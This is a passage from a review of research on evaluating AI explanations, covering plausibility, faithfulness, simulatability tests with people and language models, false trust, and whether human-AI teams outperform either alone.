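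In the legal study, Llama 3.1 agreed most with Expert B, with a kappa of 0.40. With only 30 sets of passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the agreement could be close to chance or quite good. Showing Llama some of Expert B's earlier verdicts did not help, and the three language models often disagreed with one another. The models in both this study and the CUBE study date from 2024 or earlier. Much stronger models are now available, and the low agreement may not hold for them.

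A better predictor would still predict only what people say about an explanation. Choosing explanations by these predictions can make them less faithful to the model. Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, which explains an image classifier by covering random parts of the image, to choose explanations partly or entirely by predicted rating. For a picture of a hotel, choosing entirely by rating raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap began to highlight areas that had not mattered and to omit others. For a second image, the predicted rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed.

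A milder use of the predictor did not reduce faithfulness. When Kazmierczak and colleagues ran 13 existing methods on each image and kept the explanation with the highest predicted rating, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. Each method produced its explanation without regard to the rating, so the predictor could only choose among the results.

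## Whether explanations that people rate highly help them

People's ratings of explanations can indicate usefulness only if people do better with explanations they rate highly than with those they rate poorly. Researchers have tested for this by measuring how well people predict the model's outputs, notice its errors and carry out tasks with its help.

A good rating does not guarantee any of these. The film classifier, for example, outputs "positive" whenever a review contains "plot". Someone told that "superb" was the reason for an earlier output will probably like that explanation, and will then wrongly predict "negative" for "The plot is a mess". If they are told instead that "plot" was the reason, they may find this absurd, but will predict the output correctly if they believe it.

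### What each test needs as a comparison

People can often predict a model's output without understanding the model. If the film classifier labels 90% of reviews correctly, someone who labels every review correctly will predict its output 90% of the time. Careful researchers therefore choose test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. They also withhold explanations of the test cases, because an explanation such as "superb: +0.45" reveals the output. And they measure how well people predict after seeing the same examples and outputs without explanations, since people learn something about a model from examples alone.

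To test whether explanations help people notice errors, researchers ask one group to accept or reject a model's outputs with explanations, and another group to do so without them. Comparing overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people without explanations accept 85% of both right and wrong outputs. They correctly accept 68 and correctly reject 3, for a total of 71 correct judgements. If explanations persuade people to accept 95% of both, the total rises to 76 + 1 = 77. These people are more accurate overall but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and they accept 19 of the 20 errors instead of 17. Researchers therefore need to report the acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

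A study of a task such as grading tumours, which neurosurgeons did in the study by Jin and colleagues, needs more comparisons. Some participants should see the model's output without an explanation, because an accurate output can improve a decision on its own. Researchers also have to know how accurate the people and the model are separately before they can claim complementary performance, which means that the two together are more accurate than either alone.

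A placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the case, is a useful control in any of these tests. If it works as well as a real one, people are responding to the presence of a text rather than its content. The term goes back to a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tested requests that came with empty justifications.

### Ratings and predictions

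Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first prediction experiments with all the safeguards described above except a placebic control. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

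In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

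The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's behaviour near one input, and Anchors finds an if-then rule. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the output. The prototype method shows a similar known case and the features that make it similar. The composite method combines all four. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output.

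| Explanation | Rating, film reviews | Change in accuracy, film reviews | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 points | 5.36 | +11.3 points |
| Anchors | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Without explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time for film reviews and 70.7% for income. Only the gain with LIME for income is statistically significant in the table. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. They made 20 comparisons in all, and about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

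LIME had the highest rating for both film reviews and income but clearly helped with only one of them. The composite had the second-highest rating for income but barely improved accuracy. Hase and Bansal compared each rating in the counterfactual test with whether the participant then predicted correctly. Rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. Both ranges include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predicted success, but it does not rule out a useful relation. If the true figure were near 5 points, accuracy would differ by about 15 points between explanations rated 3 and 6.

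Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested models' explanations of their own answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation misled the reader about what the model would do, even though it was factually sound.

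Chen and colleagues had language models write such follow-up questions, and people then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The measure is

precision = follow-up questions on which the model gives the implied answer ÷ follow-up questions with an implied answer

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions and the model's actual answers match five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. As a check, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell to 38%, from 83% for ordinary explanations of the same kind, so the measure detects bad explanations.

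Other annotators rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Among four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at only 0.01 to 0.02, depending on the statistic. Noisy ratings cannot easily explain this, because different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict. But nobody made predictions without explanations, so the study does not show whether the explanations helped.

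*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people's predictions of GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could well be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the question a second time, but it is far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy.

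Hong and Roth say that explanations consistently improve predictions for both people and language models, but their results support this much better for the language models than for the people. When two language models did the same kind of task, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

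### ConSim and its simulators

This is a problem for studies that replace people with language models, such as *ConSim*, which compares methods for finding concepts in a text classifier. A language model, called the simulator, tries to predict the classifier's outputs in three phases:

1. The simulator receives a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
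2. In most versions, it receives example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that influenced each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of outputs that the simulator predicts correctly, and matching prompts without explanations provide the baseline. GPT-4o-mini processed 24,560 combinations of data set, classifier, method and prompt for about $7, which would not be feasible with human participants. The best method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which treats the classifier's internal state as a weighted sum of concepts in which no weight is negative. It did better than no explanation in 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Two other methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below no explanation.

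To check the simulator, the researchers repeated some of the experiments with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. All three simulators put the same method first and ranked the rest similarly, but agreement among language models doesn't show that people would agree with them. *ConSim* cites earlier research in which language models and people reached similar conclusions, but it included no human participants and acknowledges that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

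When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, probably because the simulator took a shortcut and classified the texts itself. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed this up with other simulators and tested token attributions and written explanations as well as concepts. Some simulators that saw only the task and the class names predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several data sets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always choosing the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed few predictions. Three of the four simulators improved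 slightly, and the fourth did not improve.

Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation could score well just by revealing what the hidden labels meant. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation whose only concepts were the class names, so that it linked "Class_0" with "surgeon". It beat every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier recognises a surgeon.

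An example from Poché and colleagues suggests that a more plausible concept may not help a simulator more. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method found a concept made up of "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" that counted towards "dentist", and another found one made up of "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" that counted against it. Most people would probably prefer the first concept, but simulators scored 71.2% on average with either method. The simulators were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, and the researchers caution that larger ones may behave differently.

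### High quality scores without better decisions

Language models can also turn a list of attribution scores into a readable paragraph. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied what makes such paragraphs good. Four forecasting models predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and three language models explained the forecasts to non-experts. The researchers varied the instructions in eight ways and gave the language models attribution scores from LIME, scores from SHAP (which computes Shapley values), or no scores.

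Two language models then rated the resulting 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts and helpfulness. Ratings varied most with the model that wrote the explanation, averaging 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama 3. Providing attribution scores, which show which inputs influenced the forecast, made little difference. Explanations based on these scores averaged 4.28, and explanations written without them averaged 4.24. Only relevance to experts improved significantly, by less than 0.2 points. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

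The same group took up that question in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026). The study used the type of forecasting model, the attribution method and the instructions that had done well in the earlier study, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations. It contains five experiments with 2,730 judgements about 60 test weeks. No people took part, and the judges were again GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which stood in for non-expert readers.

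In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing among four ranges from "under 5%" to "30% or more". The second repeated this task with a placebic control, an explanation written for a different week. In the third, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges predicted whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay about the same. In the fourth, which tested learning, the judges studied five earlier weeks, with or without explanations, and then estimated the error for a new week that had no explanation. In the fifth, they decided whether a forecast was reliable. For half of the cases, the researchers had replaced the household's recent electricity use with values that were wrong for the season, such as very low use in winter.

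The next table compares judges who had an explanation with judges who had the same numerical information but no explanation. Confidence is on a five-point scale.

| Experiment | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| 2. Size of the error, real explanation | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
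| 2. Size of the error, placebic explanation | 45.0% | 45.8% | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| 3. Effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| 4. Learning from earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 5. Reliability, normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 5. Reliability, altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the gains in accuracy was statistically significant. The only clear effect on accuracy was harmful. When the inputs had been altered, the explanations halved the share of unreliable forecasts that the judges caught. The writers had described the attribution scores as if the inputs made sense, even though general knowledge about heating in winter should have raised doubts. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance.

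The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations inflate confidence through their mere presence. In the first experiment, adding an explanation to the same numbers did not significantly raise confidence. In the second, real explanations raised it significantly, the rise from placebic ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the two did not differ significantly from each other. This result is consistent with the conclusion but does not establish it. In the other three experiments, confidence changed by at most 0.07 points.

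The error-estimation task was also a poor test of whether explanations help. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 were off by between 5% and 15%, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time. In the first two experiments, the judges never reached that figure, with or without explanations. They probably lacked the information they needed to estimate the error, and the explanations could not provide it because they only restated what the judges already had.

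The choice of judges matters for the same reason. A language model can read a table of attribution scores, so a description in words adds little for it. A homeowner who cannot interpret "lag_1: +0.23" might learn much more from being told that high use last week pushed the forecast up. But Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text than the models were. Both effects are plausible, and only a study with people can show which is larger.

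Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of how explanations affect people's decisions. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more incorrect recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and model. In a study by Jesus and colleagues, people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data.

### Accepting wrong answers

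Studies often ask people how much they trust a system, but the answers may depend more on the system's errors than on its explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised self-reported trust, whether the classifier was good or bad, and random explanations lowered trust in a classifier with medium accuracy. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), trust fell sharply when the classifier's error rate rose from 3% to 30%. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust, although they changed how correct people thought individual errors were.

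Seeing which answers people accept is more informative. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering schools. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problems. Each judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

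There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers. The third saw a summary of the trace, as users of commercial systems often do. The fourth saw an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards, arguing that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, with arguments for and against the answer.

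Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a participant accepted:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
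| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

In the paper's own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. This contradicts its claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Reasoning traces led people to accept many more right answers but barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted. Only the one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, by about four points.

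People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong answers (false trust), seven percentage points less than people who saw the answer alone. This is promising, but the gap could be chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the false trust percentages have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

Participants most often rated the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them after the AI had answered. The people who saw these explanations also accepted the most wrong answers. Participants rated reasoning traces helpful least often, but reasoning traces and two-sided explanations tied for the most correct judgements.

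The relation between a participant's rating and the accuracy of the same judgement depended on the kind of explanation:

| What participants saw | Correct judgements when rated helpful | Correct judgements when rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 64.0% | 50.9% |

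When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of the answers in the study were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged more accurately. An unconvincing trace may therefore have helped people notice that an answer was wrong. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

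### Where explanations helped

The clearest gain in Hase and Bansal's study came from attributions for data in a table. Every person in the table has the same columns, so a user who learns that one column counts strongly towards a high income can apply this to the next person. A word that mattered in one film review, however, may not occur in another. In one of the study's examples, the original sentence began "A bittersweet film" and the altered one began "A teary film". The Anchors method had given "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, which doesn't show what the model outputs without that word. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions for this sentence right.

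In another example, the explanation did apply to the altered sentence, which still contained "funny" and "moment", the words LIME had identified as the main reasons for a positive output. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six predictions were right, compared with three of six before.

Participants' comments in Hong and Roth's study are consistent with this. People did well when the explanation contained a rule they could apply to the next question. For example, an explanation that many American pupils depend on programmes for free or cheaper lunches helped with a follow-up question about who is guaranteed a lunch. Explanations did not help when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned, and they could also mislead people. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous,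 but it did not.

An explanation can also help only if people can't already predict the model's answer without it. When a follow-up question was almost the same as the original, Hong and Roth's participants usually predicted the answer without an explanation. In Poché and colleagues' tests, explanations helped simulators most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could not succeed just by classifying the texts themselves.

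To notice errors, people need information that differs between right and wrong answers. A one-sided explanation gives reasons for the answer whether it is right or wrong, so it helps only if the reader can tell that the reasons for wrong answers are weaker. A two-sided explanation gives the reader possible objections to check. The saliency maps in Yang, Folke and Shafto's experiment helped people notice errors because an odd-looking map did not fit the label they had in mind.

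The effect of an explanation also depends on how much the reader already knows. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time were right 64% of the time with two-sided explanations and 47% of the time with the answer alone. Those who said they could not solve it did about ten percentage points better with two-sided explanations, reasoning traces or summaries than with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the answer were right 80% of the time without any explanation and 62% of the time with a two-sided one. Few judgements fell into that last category, so the drop may be due to chance, but none of the explanations made these participants more accurate.

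## The case for and against plausibility as a criterion

In most of these experiments, explanations that people found convincing did not reliably help them predict a model or judge its outputs. Many researchers still evaluate explanation methods by plausibility, and some train methods to increase it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Explanations are for people.
2. People can use an explanation only if it fits the way they reason.
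3. Plausibility measures that fit.

If all three are true, an implausible explanation does not serve its purpose, however accurate it is, and researchers should prefer methods that produce plausible explanations.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) supports the first premise with a distinction from the philosophy of science. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation only has to answer a question correctly, while on a pragmatic theory its quality also depends on who receives it. The paper favors the pragmatic view for machine learning because the demand for explanations comes largely from users, and an explanation they cannot understand is pointless. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) adds that users never said they wanted to understand an algorithm's mechanics.

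*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) supports the second premise by arranging the usual criteria in a hierarchy, in which an explanation must be intelligible to be useful and plausible to be intelligible, because plausibility helps people make sense of things. Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility on their list of desirable properties because they expect it to make explanations easier to accept and interpret.

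Two of these sources also discuss how plausible explanations can mislead. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* treats plausibility as one factor among several, since an explanation can make sense to a user without being faithful to the model or factually true. The 2018 paper concedes that a pragmatic theory may have to count a deceptive explanation as good. For example, if the only aim were to make more oncologists trust a diagnosis, a "hypnotizing explanation" would count as good.

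In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh go further and recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods at all. They examine six claims that would justify it:

- Plausible explanations make a model understandable.
- They make it transparent.
- They make it trustworthy.
- A person's explanation is the right answer against which to mark a model's.
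- Raising plausibility improves the explanation method.
- A plausible explanation is a sign that the output is right.

### A bee recognised by its flower

The image classifier described earlier, which recognises a bee by the flower in the picture, is a problem for the claim about understanding. A text that names the flower's features makes the classifier's heatmap understandable, but the explanation would still score badly when compared with a person's. Jin, Li and Hamarneh contrast this with a heatmap over the region viewers would have marked themselves, which viewers can understand without text by using what they know about bees.

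Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary. They concede that a very plausible heatmap can leave some ambiguity, so even "sufficient" seems too strong. A heatmap over a bee's body does not show whether the stripes or the wings mattered. They also point out that raising a heatmap's overlap with a person's marking from 0.1 to 0.4 may not help if viewers still cannot tell what the map means. A researcher who scores explanations only by overlap also has no reason to try adding text.

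A defender of plausibility can reply that the example counts only against overlap scores. Jin, Li and Hamarneh partly accept this, saying the argument applies mainly to computed similarity because people who rate an explanation may credit it for making the reasoning easier to follow.

The example also shows that the second premise is ambiguous. An explanation can fit a person's reasoning because it uses concepts they have, or because it agrees with their beliefs about what counts as a reason. "It saw a flower" fits only in the first way. People need familiar concepts to use an explanation, so the premise is true in the first sense. But they can use an explanation that conflicts with their beliefs, for example to find out that a classifier is unreliable. Measuring overlap with human rationales, or asking raters whether an explanation matches their own reasons, mostly tests agreement with beliefs.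 The argument therefore supports using familiar concepts in explanations, but not preferring explanations that give the reasons people expect.

### Transparency and trust

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives a reason to doubt the claim about transparency. Plausibility scores are based on human knowledge that is independent of the model, so they will unfairly penalise a faithful explanation of a model that works in an odd way.

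Jin, Li and Hamarneh draw the same conclusion from a causal diagram. They argue that once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility provides no further information about its faithfulness. For example, the explanation "superb" was equally plausible for both film classifiers but faithful to only one.

This does not prove that faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated across many explanations. A classifier that learns from labels people supplied may also learn some of their reasons, and faithful explanations of it would then often be plausible. Researchers have to measure how often this happens for each kind of model and method. The near-zero correlations that Basu and Chakraborty report in *ICE* suggest that they should not assume it.

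The argument about trust depends on the difference between trust in one output (local trust) and trust in the whole system (global trust). A plausible explanation can raise local trust whether or not the output is right. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation does not conflict with the doctor's own understanding, although the model itself conflicts with it. Jin, Li and Hamarneh expect users who discover such a case to lose trust in the whole system. They base this on theories of trust between people, in which one serious violation can destroy the trust built up by many good experiences. They did not follow users over time to test this.

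*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns of the opposite risk, that explanations that conflict with people's understanding may stop them from adopting a system that would improve results. If a model is right 80% of the time and its users 70%, persuading them to accept every output would raise their accuracy by ten percentage points, even though some explanations would mislead them.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh reply that winning trust this way is unethical because it leaves users open to manipulation, and that users would do no better than the model alone. The ethical objection is stronger, since a ten-point gain could matter a great deal to patients even if users do no better than the model alone. But that gain comes from the model's accuracy, so developers could try to earn the same trust by reporting the accuracy honestly.

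The study behind the neurosurgeon data offers some support for this. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked doctors to rate their trust in the model from −5 to 5, then shifted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 10. The average among the 29 who finished rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw figures on the model's performance, and was 6.6 after they had used its predictions and explanations on 25 scans.

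### Whether human reasons are the right standard

Overlap scores use a person's explanation as the right answer. Jin, Li and Hamarneh object that an explanation method, like a telescope, is meant to show what is there, so it should not be marked down for showing something unexpected. A correct explanation of a model describes the model's own decision process, which may differ from a person's.

Defenders of plausibility can reply that astronomers test a telescope by pointing it at objects they already know. Researchers can test an explanation method the same way on a model they have built to rely on known features, but they do not know whether an ordinary trained model uses the same words as people.

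The reasons people give may not describe how they decide. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

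Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a cause, they report one that seems plausible. The report will be accurate if the real cause is noticeable and happens to be plausible. The position of the stockings did not seem a plausible cause of the shoppers' choices, so they cited qualities of the stockings instead.

A human rationale can therefore sound right without describing what produced the judgement, just as an unfaithful explanation of a model can. A method such as ExpNet, which learns to mark what people would mark, may learn this fault along with the good reasons.

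An annotator who marks "superb" may be wrong about their own reasoning, but the mark is still useful because other readers can check that the word supports the label "positive". Human rationales are a reasonable standard for whether something is a good reason, but a poor one for whether a person or a model acted on it.

### What improves when plausibility rises

Plausibility depends on both the model and the explanation method. Suppose a developer works on the film classifier for a week, and its explanations become more plausible. What the developer has achieved depends on what changed:

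| What the developer changed | What the rise in plausibility may mean |
|---|---|
| The classifier | It now relies on reasons closer to people's |
| The explanation method | The same classifier now looks more reasonable |
| Both | Either of these, or some of each |

Making explanations more plausible by changing only the explanation method is dangerous. The classifier still makes the same mistakes, so a method that makes all its outputs look more reasonable also makes the wrong ones look more reasonable. Jin, Li and Hamarneh call plausible explanations of wrong outputs "misleading explanations".

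Plausibility can serve as a check on what a model has learned if the explanation method is faithful and the developer changes only the classifier. The developer can train the classifier until "superb" replaces "plot" in the explanations. The new classifier should then do better on reviews that complain about the plot.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept this benefit but object to crediting the explanation method, which has not changed. Their objection matters to researchers who compare explanation methods, but a developer who wants a better classifier can ignore it, because they do not care which part of the system produced the benefit.

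The developer has to check that training removed the bad reason rather than just hid it. In the "Iran" example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reward for imitating human rationales hid the real reason. A simple test for the film classifier is to add the word "plot" to negative reviews and see whether the output changes. Training for plausibility could also make a model worse if it discourages a useful pattern that people have not noticed.

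### Why convincing explanations may not improve accuracy

People tend to take a convincing reason as a sign that the conclusion is true. Jin, Li and Hamarneh call this the validity assumption. It works reasonably well between people, who consider it dishonest to give convincing reasons for a false conclusion, but developers of explanation methods do not usually enforce a similar norm.

Suppose the assumption fails completely, so that explanations of wrong outputs are exactly as plausible as explanations of right ones. A user who goes by plausibility will then accept an output with the same probability *a* whether it is right or wrong. If the user otherwise relies on their own answer, then

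joint accuracy = *a* × *M* + (1 − *a*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's accuracy and *H* is the user's. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. With *M* = 0.8 and *H* = 0.7, a user who accepts half the outputs reaches 0.75, and one who accepts 90% reaches 0.79. The user can match the model only by accepting everything. Jin, Li and Hamarneh's first theorem is that complementary performance is impossible under these conditions.

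Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it becomes possible. Users have to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones, by a large enough margin. Suppose the same user accepts 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and is right on 70% of cases whether or not the model is. In 1,000 cases, this happens:

| Model's output | Cases | User accepts | User decides alone | Correct in the end |
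|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 720 | 80, with 56 correct | 776 |
| Wrong | 200 | 80 | 120, with 84 correct | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 860 |

The user and the model together reach an accuracy of 0.86, which is higher than either reaches alone. The user corrects 84 of the model's errors but changes 24 of its right answers to wrong ones.

The margin needed depends on the two accuracies. In this example, a user who accepts 90% of right outputs replaces 24 right outputs with wrong answers, so they beat the model if they correct more than 24 of its errors. This happens if they accept fewer than about 83% of the wrong outputs. If the model's accuracy were 0.95, it would make only 50 errors, and the user would have to accept fewer than about 19% of them. Jin, Li and Hamarneh found the same pattern in a simulation, in which complementary performance became easier to achieve as the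 two accuracies came closer together.

The figure of 0.86 depends on the user doing equally well on the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. In practice, some cases are hard for both the user and the model. If the user were right on 80% of the cases the model gets right but only 30% of the others, their own accuracy would still be 0.70, but the joint accuracy would fall to 0.82.

### A user who knows when to overrule the model

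The first theorem also assumes that acceptance depends only on plausibility. A user might instead ignore explanations and overrule the model only when sure of their own answer. Suppose that, in 100 cases, the user is sure in 40 and right in 38 of those. In the other 60 they are mostly guessing and would be right in 32, so alone they would get 70 right. The model is right in 80% of both groups, so alone it would get 80 right, including 48 of the 60 cases where the user is unsure. If the user decides the 40 and leaves the 60 to the model, 38 + 48 = 86 answers are correct.

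This user relies on the model in 60% of cases, whether its output is right or wrong, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. That is ten points too low because the formula applies the user's average accuracy to the cases they decide alone, and this user is much more accurate than their average on those cases. So a team can be more accurate than either the user or the model alone, even when plausibility is unrelated to correctness.

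Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge that they modelled only the simplest arrangement, in which a user either lets the model decide a case or decides it without considering the model's output. A real doctor might instead treat the output as one more piece of evidence.

The example weakens the theorem but does not help the case for plausibility, since the explanations contributed nothing to the 86 correct answers. To contribute, they would have to help users tell right outputs from wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the prediction, and that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes this easy. If a model gives a contract's expiry date and quotes the clause containing it, a reader can check the date in seconds. A heatmap of a tumour shows a surgeon which areas the model used, but the surgeon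 still has to work out the grade.

### What the neurosurgeons' decisions show

Jin, Li and Hamarneh support their argument with the neurosurgeon data described earlier, in which doctors found heatmaps more plausible when their final grade agreed with the model's. The difference was statistically significant, and plausibility was still associated with agreement after adjusting for how easy each scan was. They treat this as evidence that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept an output, but call it indirect because agreement is only a rough measure of acceptance.

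The order of events is a more serious problem. According to Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, doctors first graded the scan alone, then saw the model's grade and could change their own. They then saw the heatmap, gave a final grade and rated the heatmap. After seeing it, they changed only 13 of 759 grades, 8 of them towards the model's answer. The heatmaps can therefore have produced very little of the agreement. More likely, doctors who already agreed with the model thought its heatmap matched their judgement better.

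The same study tested complementary performance directly. Of the 35 participants, 21 were residents and 29 finished all the scans. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's grade, and 88.5% with both the grade and the heatmap. The model's own accuracy was 88.0%. Neither the gain from adding the heatmap nor the participants' half-point lead over the model was statistically significant.

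Those averages give a doctor who graded two scans as much weight as one who graded 25. Counting every decision once, from the study's breakdown of who was right, gives a less favourable picture:

| Who decided | Correct decisions out of 759 | Correct when the model was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 626 (82.5%) | 50 |
| Doctors with the model's grade | 654 (86.2%) | 42 |
| Doctors with the grade and the heatmap | 659 (86.8%) | 43 |
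| Model alone | 670 (88.3%) | 0 |

Complementary performance was possible. If the doctors had kept their 50 correct answers where the model was wrong and followed it everywhere else, they would have been right 720 times, or 94.9%. Instead, they gave up 8 of the 50 after seeing the model's grade, and the heatmaps led to a net gain of only one. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues attribute this to the heatmaps, which did not describe any clinical features and so gave doctors little help in recognising a wrong grade.

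The doctors' errors also overlapped with the model's. Working alone, the doctors were right on 86% of the decisions where the model was right and 56% of those where it was wrong. Such overlap makes complementary performance harder to achieve.

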